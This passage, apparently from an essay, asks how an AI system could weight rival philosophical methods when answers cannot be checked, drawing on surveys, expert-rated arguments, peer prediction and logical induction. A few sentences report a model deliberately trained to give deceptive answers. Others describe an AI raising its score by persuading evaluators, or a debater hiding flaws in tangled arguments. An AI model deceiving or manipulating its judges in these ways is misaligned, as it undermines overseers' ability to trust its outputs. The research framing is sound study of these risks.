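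Philosophers might agree about each separate puzzle and still be unable to say which view had done better overall. For example, they might all think that the case-based view had handled knowledge better and the naturalist view had handled perception better, but disagree about how much each success was worth.

If there were a reliable way to check philosophical answers, even one that took enormous effort, the game would be hard instead of hopeless. A meta-inductivist could check a small random sample of questions, as the spam filter does, and her regret per question would shrink towards zero. For most philosophical questions, though, nobody knows of a check that all sides would accept, however much effort it took.

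### Answers that arrive late

Philosophers may find the answers, but only after a long time. If every answer arrives 99 questions late, a meta-inductivist can run 100 copies of her strategy and give them questions in rotation, so that each copy has the answer to its last question before it gets the next one. But each copy learns only from its own questions, so the group needs 100 times as many questions to reduce the permitted shortfall to the same level as without the delay.

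*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) summarises research showing that a fixed delay in feedback multiplies the regret when an adversary chooses the outcomes, but only adds to it when the outcomes come from a stable random process. In the random case, the learner does badly while she waits for the first answers and then learns at nearly the usual speed.

Suppose philosophers raise ten questions a year and settle each one a century later. The delay is 1,000 questions, so the meta-inductivist would need about 1,000 copies. With three methods, the theorem would guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05 only after about 1.4 million questions, or 140,000 years. She could do much better under favorable conditions, but she would still have to answer a century's worth of questions before learning anything about the methods. The argument about hidden answers applies to any questions that are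 never settled.

### How far philosophers agree

Agreement among philosophers is the nearest thing to a revealed answer on many questions. In late 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a 100-question survey, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Their paper, *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), reports that 80 per cent of those who answered the question accept or lean towards the view that there is an external world and that scepticism about it is mistaken. Atheism has 67 per cent support. On most other big questions, the leading view has much less. On the mind, 52 per cent think that it is physical and 32 per cent that it isn't. In ethics, 37 per cent favour theories based on virtue, 32 per cent theories based on duty and 31 per cent theories based on consequences, though some chose more than one.

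The survey also asked which philosophical methods are the most useful or important. Respondents could accept or reject each method separately.

| Method | Accept or lean towards | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | 70.9% | 11.6% |
| Empirical philosophy | 60.0% | 14.5% |
| Formal philosophy | 55.5% | 12.9% |
| Intuition-based philosophy | 49.5% | 29.0% |
| Linguistic philosophy | 46.2% | 21.5% |
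| Conceptual engineering | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| Experimental philosophy | 32.6% | 35.9% |

Intuition-based philosophy, empirical philosophy and conceptual engineering correspond roughly to the case-based, naturalist and engineering views. Each has many supporters, but at least one respondent in seven rejects it.

Few philosophers seem to change their minds. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took both this survey and an earlier one in 2009, and found that support for most positions had shifted by less than two percentage points. Changes in opposite directions would cancel out in these figures, so more individuals may have changed their minds than it appears. The sample is also limited, since most respondents belong to the analytic tradition and those who replied may differ from those who didn't.

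In his 2014 paper, Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged less than scientists on true answers to the big questions. Because disagreement is part of what makes a question big, he looks at questions that people considered big in the past rather than today's. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 open problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900, and have partly solved another seven. Chalmers says that none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* has led to universal agreement.

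Chalmers explains the continuing disagreement in philosophy by comparing it with mathematics and science, where people reach surprising conclusions from axioms or observations that hardly anyone can deny. Philosophers can usually avoid an unwelcome conclusion by rejecting a premise, without giving up much, so an argument against a theory tends to produce a more sophisticated version of the theory instead of agreement. He thinks newer methods, such as formal and experimental philosophy, have produced real insights but have not solved this problem, because people can also deny the premises that connect a formal or experimental result to a philosophical conclusion.

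Philosophers do better with small questions, especially with showing that a theory is false. One of Chalmers's examples is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. The common verdict is that the man with the stopped clock does not know the time, even though his belief is true and he has good reason to hold it, and this counts against the theory. Even so, 24 per cent of those who answered in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards it.

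The philosopher Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, he argues in *Philosophical Progress* that philosophy succeeds and fails in a pattern similar to that of other fields. People at different times have asked different big questions about the same topics, and they have often solved the earlier ones. On this view, philosophy seems to stand still because people mistake a new question, such as one about the mind, for the one their predecessors answered.

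Chalmers accepts that some questions dropped off the list because people settled them, including, perhaps, whether all people are equal, but he doubts there are enough to match the record of the sciences. For meta-induction, the number of solved problems matters more than the comparison with science, and if Stoljar is right, there may be enough to give the methods some sort of record. But someone would still have to decide which problems were solved and by which methods. Agreement alone doesn't prove that an answer is right. If philosophers came to agree because of fashion, a meta-inductivist who scored methods by the later consensus would favour those that best anticipated fashion. Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat their survey as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers tend to converge on the truth.

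Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, has suggested that philosophical problems may be philosophical because people get no clear, quick feedback on them from the world. One of his examples is what a person should value for its own sake. If he is right, the shortage of feedback will persist, because people stop regarding a question as philosophy once they find a good way to check answers to it, as happened with much of physics and psychology. A record of philosophical answers would then always lack the questions on which methods are easiest to compare.

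A critic told Dai that such problems will stay unsolved until someone finds the missing feedback. For example, people might be able to study consciousness experimentally if they could build artificial brains and vary their design. Dai replied that these experiments would help, but that some people would still say the crucial features of a brain produce only reports of experience, not experience itself. He thinks philosophers can make progress without feedback, though very slowly. He also asked what feedback could show that questions without feedback have only arbitrary answers. That is a fair reply to the critic, but slow progress that nobody can measure doesn't help anyone set weights.

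### Three scoring rules and three winners

Scoring a philosophical answer also requires a view about what the answer is for. In the 2020 survey, 56 per cent of respondents chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42 per cent chose truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. Other answers included wisdom, happiness and justice. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* observes that some philosophers have responded to the lack of agreement by denying that finding answers is a primary goal. Chalmers considers this "something of a lowering of our sights", although he accepts several kinds of progress. *Making Philosophical Progress* treats the invention of "philosophical devices" that help people think about the world as equally important. A philosopher who invented a useful distinction but drew a false conclusion from it would score well by that standard and badly by a standard of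 truth.

Each of the three metaphilosophies suggests a different scoring rule. A case-based philosopher could give an answer a point if it fits the judgement most people reach after careful thought. A naturalist could give it a point if it fits the best scientific explanation of the subject. An engineer could give it a point if people who adopt it get better at whatever they needed the concept for.

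Suppose each method has answered the same 100 questions. The table shows invented scores and the share of the weight each method would get from Schurz's exponential formula. The last row shows the meta-inductivist's prediction for a new claim if the case-based method gives it a probability of 0.9, the naturalist method 0.2 and the engineering method 0.5.

| | Case-based rule | Naturalist rule | Engineering rule |
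|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based method | 74 points, 90% | 58 points, 1% | 62 points, 2% |
| Naturalist method | 60 points, 1% | 72 points, 92% | 61 points, 2% |
| Engineering method | 66 points, 9% | 63 points, 6% | 75 points, 96% |
| Weighted prediction | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Every column has the same answers and the same weighting formula, but the meta-inductivist is fairly confident of the claim under one rule, doubts it under another and is undecided under the third. Schurz's theorem guarantees that she will do about as well as the best method by whichever of the three rules she uses, so it gives her no reason to prefer one.

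She could average the three rules. If each rule counts equally, the engineering method wins with 68 points, and the other two score between 64 and 65. But if the case-based rule counts for 60 per cent and the others for 20 per cent each, the case-based method wins. If the naturalist rule counts for 60 per cent instead, the naturalist method wins. Averaging turns a dispute about which rule is right into a dispute about how much each rule should count, and counting them equally is also controversial.

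Real scores might be less awkward than these, because a method need not do best by the rule its supporters favour. If the engineering method came first by every rule, people could give it the most weight without choosing between the rules. But they would have to apply all the rules to find that out, and somebody could always propose another rule.

### Choosing the rule by its record

A meta-inductivist might try to choose a scoring rule the way she chooses a method, by looking at how well each rule has worked. If the rules would have scored some famous past works differently, she could check which rule picked out the good ones. But she needs to know which works were good, and the supporters of the three rules would each judge the books by the same standard they use for answers. If she compares the standards by their records, she needs a further standard, and so on.

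Schurz stops a similar regress by adding rival meta-inductive strategies to the pool. This works because they all predict the same events and are scored by the same loss function. Scoring rules can't be added to the pool because they determine how many points a prediction gets rather than predicting events, and the theorem assumes that a scoring rule has already been chosen.

A supporter of one of the rules could stop the regress by using the rule to evaluate itself. The naturalist rule passes its own test if it gives its highest scores to works that helped to settle questions, but the case-based rule might pass its own test too. The two supporters would then be like Salmon's inductive and counter-inductive reasoners, who could each cite a record that supported their own rule.

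Failing such a test is more informative. Suppose case-based philosophers found, on reflection, that the works they most admired had overturned common judgements. Their rule would have given those works low scores, so they would have a reason to revise it without first accepting anybody else's. This could improve each rule separately, but several rules might pass their own tests and still favour different methods.

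### Standards that the rivals share

One reply is that the rivals already share several standards. Case-based philosophers, naturalists and engineers all object to invalid arguments, false statements about history or science, and theories that contradict themselves. A meta-inductivist could score methods by these standards alone, and none of the rivals could accuse her of taking sides.

Shared standards can eliminate bad methods. Suppose a fourth method contradicts itself on a third of the 100 questions and the other three never do. If she gives a point for each consistent answer, the fourth method will soon have almost no weight. But the other three will have equal scores, so each will keep about a third of the weight. Consistent theories can still contradict each other, and Chalmers's account of philosophical argument suggests that philosophers are good at removing contradictions from almost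 any theory. A method can also avoid contradictions by saying very little, so she would need to reward methods for answering, and the rivals may disagree about which questions are worth answering.

Philosophers do not fully agree about consistency either. In the 2020 survey, 71 per cent of those who answered said that true contradictions are impossible, but 12 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some exist. Someone who thinks that "this sentence is false" is both true and false can still object to careless contradictions elsewhere. But she would deduct points for fewer contradictions than a classical logician would, so she could score a different method highest.

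The reply is strongest when one method does at least as well as another by every standard anyone in the dispute accepts, and better by some. Everyone then has a reason to prefer the first method, however much weight they give each standard. None of the three invented methods has this advantage over another, because each does best by its own rule.

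## Substitute scores for philosophical success

A developer who can't observe whether philosophical answers are right could instead weight methods by a measurable substitute score. The score might depend on how well a method does at mathematics, how experts rate its arguments, how much other people agree with it, or what they think of its answers after longer reflection. Schurz's theorem still applies, but it limits the meta-inductivist's regret only as measured by that score.

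Her shortfall in correct answers has two parts. Let the bias of a score be the amount by which it overstates the share of someone's answers that are correct. Then

shortfall in correctness = shortfall in the substitute score + (bias for her answers − bias for the best method's answers),

where the best method is the one that is most often correct. With three methods and 1,400 questions, the theorem limits the first part to 0.05. If the score overstates her success by 0.10 more than it overstates the best method's, she can be 0.15 behind. More questions reduce only the first part. A score that overstates every method's success equally does no harm, so the main thing to find out about a substitute is which methods it favours undeservedly.

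### Questions with checkable answers

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls a question conceptual if people have no realistic way to find out the answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but can still make progress by debating arguments. Many subjects mix conceptual questions with checkable ones. Mathematicians can prove that no voting system satisfies a certain list of axioms, but not that the axioms capture what people mean by fairness.

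A meta-inductivist could score each method on mathematics problems, forecasts and other checkable questions, then use the resulting weights for conceptual questions. They could even score the three metaphilosophies this way, by using each to predict how people will judge a new puzzle about knowledge after thinking it over, and checking the predictions against a survey.

But the method that does best on settled questions may not do best on open ones. Suppose method A is right on 90 per cent of the checkable questions and 50 per cent of the conceptual ones, while method B is right on 75 and 65 per cent. After 400 checkable questions, A is 60 points ahead, and exponential weighting gives it more than 99 per cent of the total weight. The meta-inductivist then follows A on the conceptual questions, where B would have been right more often. She can't detect this from her records, which would look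 the same if A were better on both kinds of question.

This selection problem is hard to avoid. Questions become checkable when people find a calculation or an experiment that settles them, so checkable questions tend to favour methods that rely on calculation and experiment.

She can test part of her assumption by applying weights from one checkable subject to another. For example, she could set the weights using mathematics alone and see how well they would have worked for economic forecasts. If the same methods do best in every subject, that is some evidence they would do best on conceptual questions too. But each subject counts as roughly one observation, however many questions it contains, and conceptual questions may differ from all of them.

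### Disputes that people later settled

Questions that used to be philosophical are closer to the questions she cares about. In 1900 the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach still doubted that atoms existed, but within about ten years experiments on tiny particles in water had convinced nearly everyone else. To back-test a method on this question, someone would give it only what people knew in 1900 and score its answer against what they learned later.

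The main difficulty is hindsight. A philosopher today knows that atoms exist, and an ordinary language model has learned this from its training text. A developer could train a model only on texts written before 1900, but would have to remove modern introductions and footnotes from old books. The developer also couldn't use modern conversations to teach the model how to answer questions, because those might contain the answers. With so much less text, the model would probably be weak. The developer could at least instruct the same model to follow each of the three metaphilosophies in turn, so that they all had the same handicap.

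The test would also probably have too few rounds, since it can take hundreds of questions to tell two similar methods apart and a list of settled philosophical disputes would be much shorter. Some entries on the list would be controversial too. For example, Immanuel Kant held that space must obey Euclid's geometry, and many people think that general relativity refuted him. But Henri Poincaré had already argued that no experiment could refute Euclid's geometry, because physicists can always keep it by changing their other laws.

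Another bias arises when people can confirm only one of the possible answers to a question. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks someone how likely it is to go bankrupt. If the firm can pay her only if it survives, she does best to say that bankruptcy is impossible. Similarly, astronomers might one day confirm that there is life on other planets, but they could hardly confirm that there is none. A method that is scored only when people settle the question would score best by predicting that there is life.

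### Whether training on checkable tasks carries over

Developers have trained language models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If this training also improved philosophical judgement, success on checkable tasks would be a better substitute score.

Cooper and colleagues asked models to rate critiques of argumentative texts, mostly on philosophical subjects, and compared the ratings with an expert's. When a model ranked two critiques of the same text in the opposite order from the expert, its loss was the difference between the expert's two ratings. GPT-5 had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

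Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models in which one version did extra "thinking" before answering. The thinking version had a lower loss in six pairs, a higher loss in three and the same loss in one. No difference was larger than 0.015, and the margin of error for each model was about 0.02. They guess that developers train this thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training does not generalise to conceptual questions.

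The result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The versions without extra thinking also wrote out their reasoning before giving a rating, so the comparison shows only that additional reasoning added little. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Models that do better on other tests generally did better here too, with a loss of 0.127 for GPT-4.1 and 0.158 for GPT-3.5. Something that improves models in general therefore seems to improve them at this task, although newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides their training in mathematics.

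A cleaner test would train one model on mathematics alone and compare its ratings before and after. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for different training, using 763 human-written critiques of 287 positions. Comparing a model with itself also avoids the problem that losses from different rating instructions aren't comparable.

### Experts who rate arguments

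A developer could ask experts to rate philosophical arguments directly instead of using success on other tasks. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can often agree about the quality of an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion, especially if they know what the argument is responding to.

Their dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects that include ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and whether it is correct, clear, free of irrelevant material and focused on a single issue. They also gave each critique an overall rating, and took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short one.

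One position is that an "ought" can be derived from an "is". The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise is really a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. This critique got ratings between 0.95 and 1.

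Claude Opus 4, a language model made by Anthropic, gave the bad critique an overall rating of 0.9. Cooper and colleagues use a weighted loss to compare all the ratings at once. Half of it is the error in the overall rating, a fifth is the error in centrality multiplied by strength, and errors in the other ratings make up the rest. Opus 4 also gave the critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, where the main expert gave 0 for both. Its loss was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73.

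Emery Cooper rated almost all the critiques. The table shows how far other experts' ratings were from her first ratings, by the same measure.

| Rater | Critiques | Rater's average loss | GPT-5's average loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The experts agreed with her more closely than GPT-5 did, but not perfectly. Most of the large disagreements were about how to interpret the text. Some were about how much detail a critique needs, or whether the position had already allowed for the objection.

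A meta-inductivist could have each method write critiques and use the experts' ratings as its score, or have each method rate critiques and use one minus its loss. Either would ease the shortage of rounds. With three methods, Schurz's theorem implies that the shortfall is at most 0.06 after 951 critiques. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, suggest another source of small scored items. They want philosophers to check an AI tool's claims that one proposition supports another, and to review sets of propositions and inference rules much as they now review papers.

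A method can do well on these scores without understanding much. Nearly all the long critiques that the researchers wrote are good, while the models' critiques are more often bad, so a method could learn to rate critiques by their style. The choice of loss can also reward a method that doesn't assess the critiques at all. Under squared error, only a few of the best models do better than giving every critique the dataset's average overall rating, a little over 0.3.

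The experts may also share mistakes. They tried to allow for what other people find intuitive, but Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their own intuitions influenced the ratings. A naturalist who distrusts common intuitions could object to many ratings, and the other experts' agreement with Cooper would not answer the objection.

Even perfect ratings of arguments would not show which conclusions are true. In one case, the experts largely agreed about the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. This makes the ratings fairer to both sides, but the best critique of utilitarianism and the best critique of its main rival could each get 0.9, so two methods that produced them would score equally despite reaching opposite views.

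### Rewarding agreement

Other substitutes score each person's answers against other people's. The simplest gives a point for matching somebody else. Lehmann describes a game in which two players label the same picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to win by writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably can't identify the species. A method that was better informed than the rest of the pool would likewise score higher by giving the answers the others were likely to give.

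Peer prediction instead rewards an answer for the information it gives about other people's answers. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a related scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share of people who gave it / average predicted share),

using the geometric average of the predictions. An answer therefore does well if it is more common than people predicted. A second score, for accurate predictions, gives people a reason to predict honestly.

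To see why honest answers earn higher scores, suppose a large group answers the question about the stopped clock. Everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 60 per cent or 20 per cent of people are inclined to say the man knows the time. A respondent inclined to say yes takes this as evidence that the inclination is common, so she raises the probability of the 60 per cent figure to 0.75 and predicts that 50 per cent will say yes. A respondent inclined to say no lowers it to one third and predicts 33 per cent. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

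| Share inclined to say yes | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

The woman expects 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11 points, if she says yes, and −0.19 if she says no. The man expects 0.05 points from an honest no and −0.28 from a dishonest yes. So honesty gives each of them a higher expected score, as long as everyone else is honest.

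This calculation does not depend on whether the man with the stopped clock knows the time. If 60 per cent say yes, "yes" scores 0.34, whether they say so because they noticed something that the others missed or because the same fallacy misled them.

A defender could reply that surprisingly common answers are often right. Suppose 60 per cent of people think Sydney is the capital of Australia and predict that 80 per cent will agree with them. The other 40 per cent know that it isn't, but predict that 70 per cent will think it is. The correct answer is then more common than either group predicted. But this works because the better-informed people foresee the mistake, while the others expect little disagreement. Philosophers on both sides of a famous dispute know that many of their colleagues disagree, so a surprisingly common answer may only show that they misjudged its popularity.

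The evidence that these schemes make people more honest is also limited. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them and concluded that nobody should yet rely on them in science, policy or business. In one experiment, people who played a simple version of peer prediction for many rounds soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while people on a fixed fee were more honest. Many tests of the truth serum told people only that honesty would maximise their reward, without explaining the scoring, and this often worked. In one study, people said they would give away 77 per cent of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, 47 per cent after being told that honesty paid, and 44 per cent when the money was real. But the researchers might have got the same result without using the formula.

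### Peer prediction with language models

Language models can answer far more questions than people can, and developers can train them on the scores their answers receive. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have one model answer a question and then measure how much its answer helps a separate model, the expert, predict the other models' answers. If the expert gives another model's answer a probability of 0.2 before seeing the first model's answer and 0.5 afterwards, the first model scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92.

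In their main training experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers. The questions covered 85 subjects, including philosophy, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

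Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start from the same probabilities. If they don't, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium in a large enough group whose members come from the same population. The theorems don't cover models that collude.

If most models in a pool make the same mistake, the scores can favour that mistake even without collusion. An answer that repeats it might raise the expert's probability for the others' answers from 0.4 to 0.8, scoring 0.69, while a correct answer might lower it to 0.3, scoring −0.29. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong, so a good enough answer might still help the expert predict the mistakes. But it would have to explain the popular mistake as well as avoid it. Their experiments needed questions with known answers to show that the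 scores tracked accuracy, so using the scores for open philosophical questions involves the same extrapolation as before.

### Markets that need no outcome

Ordinary prediction markets pay people according to what happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that pays them according to what the last participant thinks. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give a probability of their own. After each report the market closes with some small probability. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else gets

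r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where p is the previous report, q is the person's own report and r is the final one. If someone moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and the final report is 0.8, she earns 0.17 points. If the final report is 0.4, she loses 0.17.

She does best by reporting what she expects the final report to be. If she is honest and the people after her learn from her report, she should expect the final report to equal her own probability on average, because she can't foresee which way their evidence will point. If she tries to mislead them, later evidence gradually outweighs her influence. Suppose each person's evidence points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, after 45 more people, nothing she says can shift her expectation of the final report more than 0.01 from her honest probability.

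The market also discourages empty agreement. If everyone repeats the same probability, nobody improves on the previous report and nobody earns anything.

A meta-inductivist could treat the final report as the outcome and score every method against it. The scores would be informative if the theorem's assumptions held, including the assumption that people's evidence is independent given the truth. For example, if ten people report in turn, each with evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and all of it points to yes, their reports move from 0.5 to 0.9998. But if they all relied on the same textbook, the probability should be only 0.7. If nobody notices and the final report stays near 0.9998, the first person earns about 0.34 points for moving from 0.5 to 0.7, whether or not the textbook is right.

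Participants must also start from the same probabilities and know how to interpret each other's evidence. A case-based philosopher and a naturalist may disagree about whether a common intuition is evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues consider empirical tests the most important next step.

### How often models share mistakes

The independence assumption looks doubtful for current language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better response from pairs for which the researchers already had a trusted answer. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The table gives results for the same 400 pairs of responses.

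| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, each with two prompts | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The judges in the third row come from three different companies, yet they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models made the group's errors more independent, but the majority vote of the three strong models was still more accurate, at 93.3 per cent compared with 91.5 per cent for the mixed group.

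*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that 30 answers from different small models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent answers.

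Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs that models from two companies share confident errors, but it had only 12 relevant questions and the result wasn't statistically significant. Still, the studies together give good reason not to count agreement among models as several independent opinions. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find the shared mistakes. A developer has no such set for most philosophical questions, so they can't tell whether the models agree because they are right.

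### What people endorse after reflection

A meta-inductivist could wait and score today's answers by what people think after more time and argument. Cooper and colleagues tried this on a small scale. Four experts rated 52 critiques separately, two more rated some of them, and the group then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed.

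Before the discussion, the experts' ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they differed by 0.058 to 0.069. Emery Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 away from the final average, and her ratings after she had checked her work, but before she had seen anyone else's, were 0.077 away. She therefore removed much of her initial difference on her own. GPT-5's ratings differed from the final average by 0.169. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, because the average includes the experts' final ratings.

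Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. They were about how to interpret a text, how convincing an imagined example was, and whether the position had already taken the objection into account. More time might have settled these too, but people can also come to agree because one of them is persuasive or because they are tired of arguing.

Clay and Ontiveros think that if philosophers are about equally able, are free of serious bias and can communicate well, then persistent disagreement suggests that they haven't made much progress towards the truth, and agreement makes it more likely that they have. They expect AI tools to help philosophers reach agreement for the right reasons. However, people with different metaphilosophies may disagree about what counts as serious bias, and a developer would need some way of recognising it. For example, someone who gives great weight to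 intuitions may look biased to a naturalist.

The problem is worse if the AI systems being tested also take part in the reflection. A method could then raise its score by changing what people will think later. Schurz's theorem would still hold, since it allows any sequence of outcomes, but the meta-inductivist might only be matching the most persuasive method.

Some researchers hope that a debate between two AI systems would prevent this, because each would expose the other's mistakes to a human judge. Researchers can check whether debate helps when the question has a known answer, but in philosophy they can observe only the judge's conclusion. A debater may also give an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the flaw, which is partly why Cooper and colleagues ask their experts to rate clarity. The judge's verdict would be a better substitute for philosophical success if people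 could later correct it by a procedure that both sides accepted in advance.

### Proofs as delayed verdicts

Mathematicians have such a procedure. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, shows how delayed proofs can guide the probabilities given to statements not yet proved or refuted. It describes a market in which a share in a statement is worth £1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A program gradually lists everything that follows from a set of axioms. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can run reasonably fast.

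Each day, a trader's shares have one value for each combination of truths and falsehoods that the theorems listed so far allow. A logical inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for this that simulates more and more traders, stops those who could lose more than their budgets, and sets prices at which the rest together can gain almost nothing.

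Suppose a simple program prints a new provable statement every day, but each proof takes a thousand years to find. The price of the day's statement still approaches £1. If it stayed well below that, a trader who had noticed the pattern could keep buying cheap shares and make a profit as the proofs arrived. The inductor therefore learns to use a pattern long before anyone has proved the latest statements. But this is guaranteed only in the long run, and the algorithm is much too slow for practical use.

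Philosophers have no program that lists correct answers. In mathematics, a program can eventually list every statement provable from a given set of axioms. Everyone who accepts the axioms accepts the results, and a proof never stops being valid. People who reflect on a philosophical question may never reach a verdict, and they may change their minds again next century.

Logical induction also limits the prices of statements that the program never proves or disproves. Suppose the price of such a statement fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share at 50 pence, another at 25 pence, another at 12.5 pence, and so on. She would never spend more than £1 in total, yet her shares would be worth an unlimited amount if the statement were true, a possibility the theorems never rule out. The inductor must prevent this, so the price can't approach zero or, by the same reasoning, £1. It may settle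 almost anywhere in between, and two logical inductors can settle on different prices for the same statement.

Philosophers could still prove how their claims are related. If someone proved that a theory of knowledge implies that the man with the stopped clock knows the time, the theory's price could not stay above the price of that verdict. If someone proved that the theory contradicts itself, its price would fall to zero. Two theories that are each consistent but contradict each other would have prices that add up to at most £1, and the proofs need not determine which price is higher.

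## Choosing among metaphilosophies for an AI system

A developer who finds no trustworthy score still has to give an AI system some way of doing philosophy. Reichenbach tried to choose a method without relying on its track record, by comparing how the alternatives would do in every kind of world. Neither he nor Schurz applied this reasoning to metaphilosophies, but it is easy to try.

### Three methods in three situations

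Suppose one of three things is true. People's considered judgements may track the truth about philosophical questions. Or only science may track it, because the judgements come from upbringing and evolution and have little to do with the truth. Or there may be no philosophical truth, only more or less useful concepts.

| | Judgements track the truth | Only science tracks the truth | No truth, only useful concepts |
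|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based method | Success | Failure where common judgements are mistaken | Keeps existing concepts, useful or not |
| Naturalist method | Failure where it dismisses sound judgements | Success | Explains existing concepts without improving them |
| Engineering method | Failure where a false answer is more useful | Failure where a false answer is more useful | Success |

Each method succeeds in one column and does worse than another method in the other two. For example, if considered judgements track the truth, the man with the stopped clock does not know the time, and a naturalist who sets aside the common verdict may never find this out. If only science tracks the truth, setting that verdict aside may save the naturalist from a mistake. Reichenbach's argument therefore favours none of the three methods.

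The argument would also be hard to repair. Salmon's two columns cover every possible world, because frequencies either have limits or don't. These three columns leave out mixed cases, such as a world where people judge well about right and wrong but badly about time and causation. The meaning of success also changes between columns. If it always meant finding the truth, every method would fail in the third column, and the engineering method wouldn't win in any column. If it always meant making useful concepts, the engineering method would probably win in all three.

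The table can still rule out some methods. A naturalist who ignored every scientific discovery since 1900 would do worse in the middle column than an ordinary naturalist, and presumably no better in the others.

### Copying whichever method is right

Reichenbach argued that an inductivist could test the clairvoyant and then rely on her. An AI system could similarly work out what all three methods imply and adopt the results of the right one, which would let it succeed in every column.

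But the system would have to find out which column it was in. The inductivist can count the clairvoyant's successes because everyone sees how the coin lands, whereas the three philosophical situations may look exactly alike. They may differ only in what makes an answer right, with people making the same judgements, scientists getting the same results and the same concepts being useful in all three.

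A system that relies on this evidence must therefore give the same answers in all three situations, so it is no better off than a meta-inductivist who never sees an outcome. To do better, it would need some sign of which method was right, which a score was supposed to provide.

Someone could deny that the situations look alike. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several AI systems and seeing which questions they converge on, because systems that were finding the truth should come to agree. Convergence would be some evidence that their methods work. But language models often make the same mistakes, and a naturalist would explain much of their agreement by the psychology of the people who wrote the training texts.

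### Rules that need no track record

Schurz's formula gives every method the same weight before the first round of a prediction game, and the weights never change if there are no scores. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz (2018), in *Meta-inductive Probability Aggregation and Optimal Scoring*, describe the weights in an average of probabilities as free parameters, which they fix by past success. A developer who has no record of the methods' past success has to set the weights another way or use a rule that doesn't need them.

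Suppose an AI system is helping a man who wants to give up smoking, and its developer wants it to avoid manipulating him. It has four options:

- Facts: tell him about the health risks.
- Ask first: offer to tell him about a smoker who died, and do so if he agrees.
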